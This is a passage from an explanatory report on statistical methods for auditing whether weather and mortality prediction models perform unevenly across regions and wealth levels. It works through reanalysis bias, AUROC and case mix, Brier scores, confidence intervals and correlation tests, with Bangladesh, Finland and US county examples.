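AIFS performed better at more than half of the points in both hemispheres. In the north, high-GDP areas had the lowest factor of the four subsets, so AIFS did better less often there, the reverse of the earlier result. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues consider the signals for GDP and urban areas weak, and think they mostly reflect how the model performs over land in general. Flat ground mattered more in the north, perhaps because lowlands have more weather stations. Their threshold for "high GDP" was roughly $8,000 per person after adjusting for prices, which many middle-income countries exceed. One summer of data on one variable cannot overturn the original finding, but it suggests that a wealth gradient in the gains from AIFS may depend on the season, the variable and the definition of rich.

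### When the answer key comes from a model

Every accuracy measure needs a record of what really happened. Masi and Balestriero and Olivetti and Messori both used ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF produces. It gives a value for every point on a grid with squares about 30 km wide, including places that have never had a thermometer. Meteorologists call such a reconstruction a reanalysis, and it works roughly like this:

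1. A physical weather model makes a short forecast from the previous reconstructed state of the atmosphere.
2. The system compares that forecast with the available observations from stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and satellites.
3. It adjusts the forecast towards the observations, trusting each according to its likely error.
4. The adjusted state becomes the starting point for the next short forecast.

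A reanalysis such as ERA5 stays close to observations where they are plentiful and to its own model's forecast where they are scarce. *The Rise of AI in Weather and Climate Information* (Mozaffari, Duarte and colleagues, 2026) calls an AI system trained on such data a "model-of-a-model" and lists known errors in ERA5. Its fixed map of land use misses the effects of deforestation in the Amazon, and its temperatures are wrong in the Ethiopian highlands. Its rainfall, which comes largely from the model's physics, agrees less well with observations in tropical South America, Central Africa and Southeast Asia.

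These errors can make a forecast look better than it is. Suppose the true temperature in a valley is 30 degrees and the physical model tends to give 32. If the valley has several stations, the reconstruction might give 30.2. If it has none, the reconstruction gives 32, an AI model trained on it learns to predict 32, and the audit finds no error even though the forecast is 2 degrees too warm. Poor countries have fewer stations, so this problem would tend to hide more error there. It could account for part of the lower raw error that Masi and Balestriero found in low-income countries, since all six of their models had trained on ERA5. Satellites observe the whole globe, so the problem should be smaller for air temperature 1.5 km up than for temperature at the ground.

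Forecasts can instead be checked at weather stations, and *WeatherReal* (2024) proposes a benchmark built on station observations for this reason. The choice of reference data can change which model scores better. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues used ECMWF's operational analysis, which also blends observations with a model, and found AIFS ahead at most points. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) used weather stations to compare ensemble versions, which issue many forecasts at once to show the uncertainty. It found the physical system ahead in all three regions, the tropics and the northern and southern mid-latitudes, at every range up to 15 days. AIFS scored about 4.6% worse a day ahead and 3.7% worse ten days ahead. The two comparisons used different versions of the models and different measures, so the reference data may explain only part of the reversal.

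Statistical correction changed the regional pattern again. After each system's forecasts were adjusted to fit past station records, AIFS was more accurate in the tropics at every forecast range. In the northern mid-latitudes, the physical system remained more accurate with one of the two correction methods. A country that can correct forecasts with its own station data might therefore choose a different model from a country that can't.

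Stations are not a perfect reference either. A thermometer measures one spot, while a forecast describes the average over a square many kilometres wide, and in hilly country the two can differ by several degrees even if both are right. Stations also tend to be at airports and in towns, and an audit based on them leaves out places without any, which are disproportionately poor. A sensible audit uses both references, states how many stations each region has, and treats a gradient that appears with only one reference as unsettled.

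### Why AUROC is lower where people are alike

Predictions about people have a similar problem. AUROC compares random pairs of people, and people with similar risks are harder to rank. A region's AUROC therefore depends on its case mix, meaning how widely its residents differ in true risk. When the outcome is rare and the model is correct, this relationship has a simple formula.

1. Give each child a score equal to the natural logarithm of the odds of dying. The odds are the probability of dying divided by the probability of surviving. For a rare outcome the odds are almost the same as the risk, so the risk is about e raised to the power of the score.
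2. Assume that the scores in a region follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with average m and spread s.
3. Children who die are not a random sample of all children, because a child's chance of being among them is proportional to the risk. Multiplying the bell curve by e to the power of the score x changes its exponent from −(x − m)²/2s² to −(x − m)²/2s² + x, which equals −(x − m − s²)²/2s² plus a constant. That is the same bell curve moved up by s². The children who die have an average score of m + s² and the same spread s.
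4. Since deaths are rare, the survivors are nearly everyone. Their average is about m and their spread about s.
5. Take a random child who died and a random survivor. The difference between their scores has an average of s² and a spread of s√2. AUROC is the probability that this difference is above zero, which is the normal cumulative probability of s² ÷ (s√2), or s/√2.

The average score m has dropped out, so for rare outcomes a high death rate does not in itself lower the AUROC. Only the spread matters:

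| Spread of scores (s) | Odds for a child one spread above average, compared with the average child | AUROC of a correct model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 0.58 |
| 0.6 | 1.8 times | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | 2.7 times | 0.76 |
| 1.5 | 4.5 times | 0.86 |
| 2.0 | 7.4 times | 0.92 |

If s is 1 in one region and 0.6 in another, an audit will measure an AUROC of 0.76 in the first and 0.66 in the second, even though the model's predicted risks are exactly right in both. This illustrates the point by Pfohl and colleagues that the best possible model generally scores differently in groups whose circumstances differ.

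Case mix can make AUROC rise or fall with regional wealth. In a poor rural region where nearly every family lives far from a hospital and owns little, the model's scores may be similar and the AUROC low. A region that contains both villas and slums may have a wide spread of scores and a high AUROC. AUROC will also usually fall if the auditor tests a model only on children whom clinics have already referred to hospital, because this leaves out the children with the lowest risks.

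The auditor can estimate how much of a gap comes from case mix by simulating the outcomes of a region's children many times, as though every predicted risk were correct. A child with a predicted risk of 4% then dies in about 4% of the simulations. The average AUROC across the simulations is the score that a correct model would get with that region's mix of children. If the average and the real AUROC are both 0.66, case mix can account for the whole gap. If the average is 0.76 and the real AUROC is 0.66, the model ranks children there less well than it would if its predictions were correct.

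This check can show that a model predicts as well as its inputs allow, but not whether those inputs are good enough. Suppose flooding kills many children in one region and the model has no data on floods. Its predictions there will be bunched together, so the simulations will give a low AUROC, and the real AUROC may match it. Case mix would then seem to fully explain the low AUROC, even though a model with flood data would do better.

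### The Brier score and the base rate

Some auditors prefer the Brier score, which is the mean squared error of predicted probabilities. The outcome counts as 1 if the child died and 0 if not. A prediction of 10% has a squared error of 0.1² = 0.01 for a child who survived and 0.9² = 0.81 for a child who died. Lower scores are better. The score depends on both ranking and calibration, so a developer cannot improve it as easily as AUROC by focusing on only one of them.

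The Brier score depends heavily on the base rate, the share of people who have the outcome, which is a drawback in a geographic audit. If a model gives every child in a region the region's average risk, its Brier score is the base rate multiplied by 1 minus the base rate. On the Coast in the earlier example, where 10 of every 1,000 children die, that is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. In the Hills, where 50 of every 1,000 die, it is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. The model doesn't distinguish higher-risk from lower-risk children within either region, but its score is nearly five times worse in the Hills.

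A useful model in the Hills can look worse than an uninformative one on the Coast. Suppose half the children in the Hills have a risk of 9% and half a risk of 1%, and the model assigns each child the correct risk. Its Brier score is 0.0459, hardly better than the 0.0475 of an uninformative model in the Hills and far worse than the 0.0099 of one on the Coast. Yet nine out of ten deaths in the Hills occur in the half that the model marks as high-risk. Comparing raw Brier scores would usually make a model seem to serve poor regions badly simply because more children die there.

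The skill formula removes most of this dependence. If the rival gives everyone the local base rate, the Brier skill score in the Hills is 1 − 0.0459/0.0475, or about 0.03, and the uninformative model scores 0 in both regions. The model's skill score is this low even though its AUROC is about 0.71. Skill scores for rare outcomes are usually small because nobody can know which individual children will die, so the auditor should compare them between regions without expecting them to approach 1.

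The critical success index, which forecasters of heavy rain use, also depends on the base rate. It divides correct rain warnings by the sum of correct warnings, missed rain and false alarms. Suppose a model catches 80% of the wet hours in every region and wrongly predicts rain in 5% of the dry ones. In 1,000 hours where 200 are wet, it makes 160 correct warnings, misses 40 wet hours and gives 40 false alarms, so its index is 160/240, or 0.67. Where only 50 of the 1,000 hours are wet, its index is about 0.41. The drier region looks much worse served, although the model's error rates are the same in both.

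*An Operational Deep Learning System for Satellite-Based High-Resolution Global Nowcasting* (2025) used this index to evaluate Global MetNet, an AI model that predicts rain a short time ahead. The paper reports that Global MetNet's scores in the tropics and the Global South are comparable to, and mostly better than, those of HRES in the mid-latitudes and the Global North, and concludes that this effectively eliminates the accuracy gap under certain conditions. Forecasts in the South have improved a great deal, but comparing the new model there with an older one in the North does not show that Global MetNet works equally well in both. Global MetNet also predicted heavy rain too often, and extra warnings can raise the index if they catch enough storms that would otherwise have been missed.

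### One national cut-off

Programmes often turn a predicted risk into a yes-or-no decision. A ministry might send a health worker to every child with a predicted risk of death of 3% or more. The natural measure is then sensitivity, the share of deaths that occur among the children the model flags. If the ministry applies the same cut-off everywhere, sensitivity will be lower where deaths are rarer, even if the model predicts every child's risk correctly.

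Suppose the model is correct in two regions, the richer Coast and the poorer Hills, and the spread of scores is 1 in both. Only the base rates differ, at 1% on the Coast and 5% in the Hills.

| Measure | Coast | Hills | Region that looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.76 | 0.76 | Neither |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.010 | 0.045 | Coast |
| Brier skill score | 0.01 | 0.06 | Hills |
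| Share of all children flagged | 5% | 54% | – |
| Sensitivity at the 3% cut-off | 27% | 85% | Hills |
| Share of survivors wrongly flagged | 5% | 53% | Coast |

A child on the Coast reaches the 3% cut-off only if their risk is far above the local average, so the model misses most of the deaths there. In the Hills, the cut-off is below the average risk, and the model flags more than half of all children. An auditor who looked only at sensitivity would report that the model neglects the rich region, while one who looked only at false alarms would report that it burdens the poor region. Both patterns would disappear if the regions had the same base rate, and neither comes from an error in the model.

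The ministry could instead flag the riskiest tenth of children in each region. The flagged children would then include between a third and two-fifths of those who die in both regions, so the gap in sensitivity would almost vanish. But a child in the Hills with a risk of 5% would no longer get a visit, while a child on the Coast with a risk of 3% would. The new rule would narrow the sensitivity gap without changing the model's predictions.

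## Telling a regional gap from sampling noise

Auditors estimate a region's accuracy from a limited number of test cases, and the estimate would have been different if surveyors had visited other households. Before interpreting a gap between regions, auditors need to know how large a gap chance alone would produce. Fahim and colleagues' study of child deaths in Bangladesh is a good example because it reports the number of births and deaths in every division.

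### The Bangladesh study

Fahim and colleagues used four rounds of Bangladesh's DHS, from 2011, 2014, 2017 and 2022, which cover 33,962 births and 1,290 deaths before age five. They trained their models on the 2011 and 2014 rounds, used 2017 to choose a design and calibrate it, and tested on 2022. The models used 26 features, including the mother's age and education, birth order and the time since the previous birth. The main model was a small neural network, but a much simpler logistic regression did about as well.

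The team also tested the same kind of model in other ways that are common in research on DHS data:

| Test design | Test births | Deaths | AUROC | Children to follow up per death found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random fifth of all four rounds | 6,793 | 258 | 0.775 | 5.6 |
| Train on 2011 and 2014, test on 2022 | 11,538 | 355 | 0.730 | 7.6 |
| Random fifth of the 2022 round | 2,308 | 71 | 0.669 | 11.0 |

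The last column assumes that health workers follow up the 10% of children with the highest predicted risk. In the 2022 test, that group included 152 of the 355 children who died. A planner who relied on the first row would budget for too few health workers.

Most of the difference between the rows comes from which births each design tested. The AUROCs of the first two designs differed by only 0.006 on the 2,387 births that both tested, and those of the last two differed by 0.011 on the 2,308 births they had in common. The earlier rounds had higher death rates, and the features predicted those deaths better, so a test that mixes the years overstates how well a model meant for 2022 would perform. The 0.669 is also based on only 71 deaths, so its margin of error is about ±0.07, which includes 0.730.

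### The standard error of an AUROC

To compute the AUROC, the auditor finds, for each child who died, the share of surviving children to whom the model gave a lower risk, and then averages those shares. Dhaka had 41 deaths in the 2022 test, so each death has a weight of 1/41, or 0.024, in the division's AUROC. If three of those children had moved from the bottom of the risk ranking to the top, Dhaka's AUROC would have risen from 0.667 to 0.740.

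The standard error measures how much a figure typically varies from one sample to another. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula for it:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (d − 1)(P₁ − A²) + (s − 1)(P₂ − A²)] ÷ (d × s)

Here A is the AUROC, d the number of deaths and s the number of survivors. P₁ is the probability that the model ranks two random children who died both above one random survivor. P₂ is the probability that it ranks one random child who died above both of two random survivors. An auditor without the individual predictions can use the approximations P₁ = A/(2 − A) and P₂ = 2A²/(1 + A).

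For Dhaka, with 41 deaths and 1,690 survivors:

1. A² is 0.445, P₁ is 0.500 and P₂ is 0.534.
2. The three terms in the square brackets are 0.2, 2.2 and 150.1, which add up to 152.5.
3. Dividing by 41 × 1,690 gives 0.0022, and the square root of that is 0.047.
4. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, so it runs from 0.58 to 0.76.

Almost the whole total comes from the third term, which grows with the number of survivors. The formula then divides by that number, so the survivors nearly cancel out and the precision depends almost entirely on the number of deaths. Surveying twice as many surviving children would hardly narrow Dhaka's interval. Halving the interval's width would take four times as many deaths, or about 164.

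The table lists the divisions from poorest to richest. The last two columns, and the tests below that use them, are this report's own calculations from the study's counts and do not account for survey clustering.

| Division | Births | Deaths | AUROC | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mymensingh | 1,381 | 43 | 0.735 | 0.044 | 0.65–0.82 |
| Rangpur | 1,345 | 50 | 0.725 | 0.041 | 0.64–0.81 |
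| Barisal | 1,276 | 43 | 0.730 | 0.044 | 0.64–0.82 |
| Sylhet | 1,393 | 63 | 0.753 | 0.036 | 0.68–0.82 |
| Chittagong | 1,965 | 58 | 0.725 | 0.038 | 0.65–0.80 |
| Rajshahi | 1,167 | 28 | 0.756 | 0.054 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Khulna | 1,280 | 29 | 0.700 | 0.055 | 0.59–0.81 |
| Dhaka | 1,731 | 41 | 0.667 | 0.047 | 0.58–0.76 |

All eight intervals include the national figure of 0.730. The gap between Rajshahi and Dhaka is 0.089 with a standard error of 0.071, so the data are consistent with anything from a gap of 0.23 in Rajshahi's favour to one of 0.05 in Dhaka's.

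The formula treats every child as an independent case. As *Artificial Intelligence for Breast MRI Lesion Classification* (2026) notes, it may understate the uncertainty when several cases come from the same patient. DHS children share mothers and villages, which could have a similar effect. The effect seems small here, because Fahim and colleagues' national interval is about as wide with an adjustment for the survey's design (0.693 to 0.752) as without it (0.700 to 0.758).

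### The bootstrap

An auditor who has the individual predictions can use the bootstrap instead of a formula:

1. Draw 1,731 births at random from Dhaka's 1,731, putting each one back after drawing it. Some births will appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Compute the AUROC of this new sample.
3. Repeat the first two steps a few thousand times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

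For DHS data, the auditor should draw whole clusters instead of single births in the first step.

Fahim and colleagues used 2,000 such samples for their national interval. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives almost the same interval, 0.700 to 0.760. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* (2014) compared the formula with a method that uses the individual predictions, on forty sets of results. The two agreed closely and differed most on two sets with only eight and sixteen positive cases. No method is reliable with so few events, and the bootstrap can only resample the few deaths that surveyors recorded.

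### Testing all the regions together

Cochran's Q tests whether the differences among all the regions are larger than chance would produce:

1. Give each region a weight of 1 divided by its squared standard error, so that precise figures count for more.
2. Compute the weighted average AUROC. For the eight divisions it is 0.726.
3. For each region, square the difference from the average and multiply it by the weight.
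4. Add up the results.

If the true AUROC were the same everywhere, Q would average the number of regions minus 1 (the degrees of freedom), which is 7 for Bangladesh. Bangladesh's Q is about 2.7, of which Dhaka contributes 1.6. Sampling noise alone would produce a larger Q about nine times in ten, so the regions differ less than noise would usually make them differ. Medical researchers use the same statistic to compare AUROCs from different studies, as in *Carcinoembryonic antigen and cytokeratin-19 fragments for assessment of therapy response* (2017).

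With so few deaths, the test can easily miss real differences between divisions, so a low Q does not prove that the model works equally well in all of them. Suppose the true AUROCs had a standard deviation of 0.03, which would typically put the best and worst of eight divisions about 0.085 apart. Q would then average about 10, below the 14.1 needed for significance at the 5% level, so a real gap as large as the observed one would probably go undetected. By Hanley and McNeil's sample-size method, an auditor would need roughly 420 deaths in each of two regions to have an 80% chance of telling an AUROC of 0.70 from one of 0.75, but the whole 2022 survey recorded only 355.

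Q also tests for differences of any kind. The study makes the more specific claim that accuracy falls as divisions get richer, and a test for that pattern has a somewhat better chance of detecting it.

### Why the largest gap is misleading

Many audits report the gap between the best and worst regions. This figure is biased upwards because sampling noise has usually raised the best region's score and lowered the worst region's. If the Bangladesh model had the same true AUROC in all eight divisions, noise alone would still put the highest and lowest estimates about 0.13 apart on average, which is more than the observed gap of 0.089.

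Sampling noise generally exaggerates regional gaps more as the number of regions grows, because more regions mean more chances of an extreme result and fewer test cases in each. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) divided 5,000 simulated people into 5 to 150 groups and computed six common summaries of the differences between groups, including the gap between best and worst. All six overstated the true differences, and the error grew with the number of groups. The same model would therefore tend to look less even when audited across 64 districts than across eight divisions.

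To correct for noise, they measure the variance between regions and subtract the average squared standard error. In Bangladesh, the observed variance is 0.0008 and the average squared standard error is 0.0021. The difference is negative, so they estimate the true variance as zero.

Putting a bootstrap interval around the spread can still make noise look like a real gap, because each resample adds a second layer of noise to the noise already in the data. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups of 50 people for whom a model was equally accurate. In 1,000 simulations, ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance between groups never contained the true value of zero, with or without subtracting one layer of noise. When they subtracted both layers, the intervals contained zero 99.7% of the time. They then audited a model that predicts whether Americans earn more than $50,000 a year. With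 the ordinary method, the model seemed clearly better at recognising high earners in some age and racial groups than in others. After the correction, the data were also consistent with no difference.

### Checking the calibration claim

Fahim and colleagues also describe calibration as stable across the divisions. Their evidence is that the Brier score ranged from 0.021 in Khulna to 0.042 in Sylhet. But that score depends heavily on the death rate, and a model that gave every child the division's average risk would do almost as well:

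| Division | Death rate | Score from the death rate alone | Model's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khulna | 2.3% | 0.022 | 0.021 |
| Sylhet | 4.5% | 0.043 | 0.042 |

Serious calibration errors can also have little effect on the Brier score. If a model gave every child in Sylhet the national risk of 3.1%, it would predict about a third too few deaths there, but its Brier score would be only 0.0002 worse.

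A better check is to compare the sum of the predicted risks in each division with the number of deaths there. This is noisy too, because a count as small as Khulna's 29 deaths can easily be 10 higher or lower by chance. An auditor using the 2022 round could detect a model that predicted twice as many deaths as occurred in Khulna, but not one that was off by a fifth.

### Intervals that hold for every region at once

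A 95% interval misses the true value one time in 20. Among eight independent intervals, the chance that at least one misses is 34%, and among 70 it is 97%. The simplest solution, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% error rate by the number of regions. With eight regions, each interval extends 2.73 standard errors either side of the estimate instead of 1.96, and Dhaka's widens to 0.54–0.80.

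The correction is wider than necessary when groups overlap, as they do if an audit covers the divisions, the country's rural areas, and the rural part of each division. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, use the bootstrap to account for the overlap:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample of the test data.
2. For every group, measure how far its result in the sample is from its result in the real data, on a scale that allows for the group's size.
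3. Record the largest of these differences.
4. Repeat many times and find the value that the largest difference stays below in 95% of the samples.
5. Use that value to set the margin for every group.

The intervals then all hold at once 95% of the time, at least in large samples. In a simulation with only 100 test cases, intervals meant to hold 90% of the time held 84% of the time. The proofs also cover only measures that average a score over individual cases, such as the share of correct predictions or the squared error, which excludes the AUROC because it compares pairs of cases.

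Cherian and Candès recommend a looser standard for an auditor who wants a list of regions to investigate, since a false alarm does less harm than wrongly declaring a region well served. They limit the expected share of false alarms on the list, for example to 10%. The auditor calculates each region's p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as bad, and sorts the regions from lowest to highest p-value. With eight regions, the first p-value must be below 10% × 1/8, the second below 10% × 2/8, and so on. The auditor flags every region up to and including the last one that passes. Dhaka's p-value is about 10%, far above the 1.25% it would need, and no other division comes close to its threshold.

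### Partial pooling

An auditor can also improve the regional estimates themselves. Partial pooling moves each region's figure towards the average, and moves noisy figures furthest:

estimate = w × regional figure + (1 − w) × average, where w = T² ÷ (T² + SE²)

T is the standard deviation of the true AUROCs across regions. If T were 0.03, Dhaka's own AUROC would get a weight of 0.29, and its estimate would rise from 0.667 to 0.709. Rajshahi's would fall from 0.756 to 0.733, and Sylhet's from 0.753 to 0.737. Sylhet would then rank above Rajshahi because it had more than twice as many deaths, so its high AUROC is less likely to be due to chance. The gap between the best and worst divisions would shrink from 0.089 to 0.028. If T is zero, as Lum and colleagues' method suggests, every division's estimate is the average, 0.726.

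Pooling towards a plain average may not reduce error much. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, estimated the accuracy of phi-4, a Microsoft language model, on 34 types of task from about 27 graded answers per type. The typical error was 8.2 percentage points without pooling and barely lower with pooling towards a plain average. The error fell to 5.9 points when they also used information about how difficult each question had been for earlier models and which tasks were related.

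A geographic auditor could similarly pool each region's estimate towards a value predicted from the region's characteristics. Wealth would be a poor choice of characteristic if the audit tests for a wealth gradient, because pooling would move the estimates towards a line based on wealth and make the gradient look cleaner than the data justify.

Pooling can also hide a real failure in a small region. Suppose a model classifies 91% of households correctly nationally but only 60% in a region with 20 test households. If the true regional accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 points, the pooled estimate for that region would be about 86%. Pooled figures are the best single guesses for most regions, but an auditor should also publish the raw figures and the number of test cases.

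### The Finnish mortality model

National registers provide far more deaths than a survey. Vabalas, Hartonen and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-based prediction of one-year mortality in Finland*, trained a neural network on up to 50 years of health and social records to predict who would die within a year. The data covered about 5.4 million people, of whom 54,721 died in the years being predicted. The test set was a random fifth of these people, so it would contain roughly 11,000 deaths, about thirty times as many as the Bangladesh test set. The national AUROC was 0.944, with an interval from 0.942 to 0.946.

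AUROC ranged from 0.881 to 0.964 across Finland's roughly 70 regional municipalities. The article's text does not give the number of deaths or an interval for each municipality, although the researchers left out any group with fewer than five deaths. A municipality of 20,000 people would have about 41 deaths in the test set, the same number as Dhaka. Scaling up the national margin of error gives a standard error of about 0.017 for a municipality of that size. The standard deviation across all the municipalities was 0.016, so noise could explain much of the variation.

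Vabalas and colleagues point to two neighbouring municipalities, Pohjois-Satakunta (0.964) and Luoteis-Pirkanmaa (0.890). They repeatedly shuffled people between the two places (a permutation test), and the shuffled gap exceeded the real one less than once in 1,000 shuffles. But 70 municipalities form about 2,400 pairs, and two or three of them would pass such a test by chance even if the model worked equally well everywhere.

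The result for Lapland, in the north, is more convincing. The AUROC was 0.924 there and 0.939 in the rest of the country, and chance would produce a gap this large about twice in 1,000 tries. Lapland combines six municipalities, so its AUROC is based on many more deaths. Even if the researchers had picked Lapland because it was the worst of Finland's 19 regions, a Bonferroni correction would raise the probability only to about 4%.

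The clearest gap in the study is between rich and poor people. The researchers divided people over 65 into ten groups by pension size, with the same number of deaths in each so that the AUROCs would be about equally precise. The AUROC was 0.824 in the group with the smallest pensions and 0.874 in the group with the largest. With roughly 900 deaths per group, that gap is more than four times its standard error. The gap remained after they matched the groups for age and sex, and after they retrained the model without pension data.

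## Testing whether accuracy follows wealth

Auditors usually look for a wealth gradient by correlating each region's accuracy with its wealth.

### Two kinds of correlation

Pearson correlation, written r, measures how closely the regions follow a straight line. Take five invented regions, one of them a rich capital:

| Region | Wealth | Accuracy | Wealth minus average | Accuracy minus average | Product |
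|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 80% | −30 | 1.6 | −48 |
| B | 20 | 81% | −20 | 2.6 | −52 |
| C | 30 | 80% | −10 | 1.6 | −16 |
| D | 40 | 81% | 0 | 2.6 | 0 |
| Capital | 100 | 70% | 60 | −8.4 | −504 |

The products add up to −620. The auditor multiplies the sum of squared wealth differences (5,000) by the sum of squared accuracy differences (89.2), takes the square root, and divides −620 by the result. This gives a correlation of −0.93. The apparently strong gradient depends on the capital, which contributes most of the −620. Without the capital, the correlation is +0.45.

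Rank (Spearman) correlation applies the same formula to the regions' ranks on wealth and accuracy, with tied regions sharing a rank. The capital then counts only as the richest and least accurate region, however extreme its figures. The rank correlation is −0.32. When the two measures differ this much, the auditor should plot the points and check whether one region dominates the result.

Neither measure shows how large the gradient is. If accuracy falls in a perfectly straight line from 90% in the poorest region to 89.9% in the richest, r is −1. The auditor also needs the slope, which is the change in accuracy for a given change in wealth.

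### The Bangladesh gradient

Fahim and colleagues published the first version of their study of child deaths in February 2026. They reported a correlation of −0.62 between a division's wealth and the model's AUROC, meaning that the model ranked children's risk more accurately in poorer divisions. They called this a "wealth paradox" and described the tool as production-ready. In the revision, they report almost the same correlation but call the gradient hypothesis-generating.

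| | First version | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | −0.62 | −0.63, or −0.75 with another wealth measure |
| p-value | about 0.10 | 0.09, or 0.03 with the other measure |
| Rank correlation | about −0.55 | about −0.4 |

The rank correlations, and the p-value for the first version, can be calculated from the published figures. For the revision, the division table shown earlier is enough. The AUROC ranks from the poorest division to the richest are 6, 3.5, 5, 7, 3.5, 8, 2 and 1, where 1 is the lowest AUROC. These ranks give a correlation of about −0.4, and a correlation at least that strong in either direction arises by chance about three times in ten.

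The gradient depends on the two richest divisions, Khulna and Dhaka, which have the two lowest AUROCs. Among the other six, the rank correlation is about +0.35, so accuracy if anything rises with wealth. In the first version's table, removing Dhaka alone moves the Pearson correlation from −0.62 to about −0.28. Dhaka still belongs in the final result, since the model may really work worse there. But the result is then evidence about Dhaka, whose AUROC is based on 41 deaths, and only weak evidence about wealth in general.

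The stronger result of −0.75 comes from measuring each division's wealth over all the survey rounds rather than only in 2022, the test year. An auditor who tries several measures has several chances of a low p-value. With two measures, the Bonferroni correction doubles the p-value from 0.03 to 0.06. The all-period measure is also harder to defend because the wealth index is relative to each survey and Bangladesh split Mymensingh from Dhaka division in 2015, after the first two rounds. Unless the team reassigned the Mymensingh households from those rounds, their wealth counts towards Dhaka's average.

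### What eight regions can show

The usual 95% interval for a correlation uses the Fisher transformation, which stretches the scale near −1 and 1 so that the sampling error is about the same everywhere:

1. Compute z = ½ ln[(1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)]. For r = −0.63 this gives −0.74.
2. The standard error of z is 1 ÷ √(n − 3), where n is the number of regions. With eight regions it is 0.45.
3. Go 1.96 standard errors either side, from −1.62 to 0.14.
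4. Convert both ends back to correlations, which gives −0.92 and +0.13.

The data therefore fit anything from an almost perfect gradient to a slight one in the opposite direction.

The same formula shows how many regions an audit needs for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation at the 5% level:

| True correlation, in either direction | Regions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | about 10 |
| 0.6 | about 20 |
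| 0.3 | about 85 |
| 0.13 | about 460 |

An audit of eight regions has only about a one in three chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.6 between accuracy and wealth. The estimated correlation has to exceed 0.71 to be significant, so any audit that does detect the correlation will overestimate it.

Noise in the accuracy figures makes a real gradient even harder to see. Suppose the true AUROCs of Bangladesh's divisions had a standard deviation of 0.03 and fell exactly linearly as wealth rose. Each division has so few deaths that the sampling error is larger, about 0.046, so the correlation between wealth and the measured AUROCs would average only about −0.55. The reported −0.63 is slightly stronger than that, so chance probably contributed to it.

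### The permutation test

The p-value of 0.09 comes from a standard formula that assumes the accuracy figures are roughly normally distributed. A permutation test avoids that assumption by asking how often shuffled data would give a correlation as strong as the real one:

1. Compute the correlation between the regions' wealth and their accuracy.
2. Shuffle the wealth figures and give each region one of them at random.
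3. Compute the correlation again.
4. Repeat many times. Eight regions have only 40,320 possible orders, so a computer can try them all.
5. The p-value is the share of orders in which the correlation is at least as strong as the real one, in either direction.

If accuracy is unrelated to wealth, the real order is just one of many possible orders, and there is no reason for it to stand out.

The revision of the Bangladesh study instead reassigns the model's predictions at random among all the births in the test set, then recomputes each division's AUROC and the correlation with wealth. The shuffled correlations ranged from −0.72 to +0.70, and the p-value was 0.099. This shuffling destroys the model's ability to predict deaths anywhere, so each division's AUROC would be close to 0.5. The test therefore measures how easily a useless model could produce such a gradient by chance, but the relevant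 comparison is a model that works equally well in every division.

The mistake makes little difference here because a correlation does not depend on the scale of the figures. Eight noisy AUROCs around 0.5 give much the same spread of chance correlations as eight around 0.73. The mistake could matter more in an audit where a few regions have far fewer test cases than the others.

### The authors' explanation

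Fahim and colleagues explain the gradient with the epidemiologic transition, a theory that the main causes of death change as a country develops. In poorer places, more children die from infections and malnutrition, which are related to things a survey records, such as the mother's education and household wealth. As those deaths become rarer, a larger share of the remaining deaths come from birth defects and oxygen deprivation at birth, which are hard to predict from a household survey. The first version concluded that Dhaka's low AUROC reflected the causes of death there, not a failure of the model. It recommended cash transfers, nutrition programmes and home visits for individual families in the poorer divisions, and better neonatal and emergency care in Dhaka.

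The study has some evidence for this over time. When the team trained and tested the model within a single survey round, the AUROC was 0.768 in 2011, 0.753 in 2014 and 0.669 in 2022, while the share of children who died fell from 4.6% to 3.1%. The drop in AUROC from 2011 to 2022 is about twice its standard error.

The evidence across divisions is weaker. If the explanation is right, the AUROC should be higher where more children die. The correlation between AUROC and death rate is about +0.53, with a p-value of about 0.18. Rajshahi, Dhaka and Khulna all have death rates of 2.3% to 2.4%, but Rajshahi has the highest AUROC in the country and Dhaka the lowest. The model's data also don't include causes of death, so they cannot show whether those causes differ between divisions as the explanation requires. The explanation is plausible, but the gap between divisions that it is meant to explain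 may be only noise. Planners who acted on the first version would have stopped targeting individual families in Dhaka because of that gap.

### Weak correlations in thousands of counties

With thousands of regions, the opposite problem arises, and a correlation can be highly significant but tiny. Erfani and Frias-Martinez (2023), in *A fairness assessment of mobility-based COVID-19 case prediction models*, audited two kinds of model that predict COVID-19 cases from past cases and people's movements, as recorded by their smartphones. One was a linear regression and the other a time-series model. They fitted each model separately in 3,036 US counties, using data from April to December 2020, and measured the average error as a percentage of actual cases. They then computed the rank correlation between a county's error and its characteristics. These are the results for the linear regression:

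| County characteristic | Correlation with error, one day ahead | Seven days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Household income | −0.13 | −0.08 |
| Smartphone ownership | −0.14 | −0.09 |
| Share of residents with a degree | −0.13 | −0.09 |
| Population | −0.11 | −0.07 |
| Median age | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Rurality | 0.21 | 0.15 |

Both income correlations have a p-value below 0.001. The 95% interval for the first runs from about −0.16 to −0.09, so the correlation is almost certainly not zero if the counties are independent. But income accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the counties' error ranks. In a random pair of counties, the richer one would have the smaller error about 54% of the time. With a correlation of −0.63, that would be about 72%.

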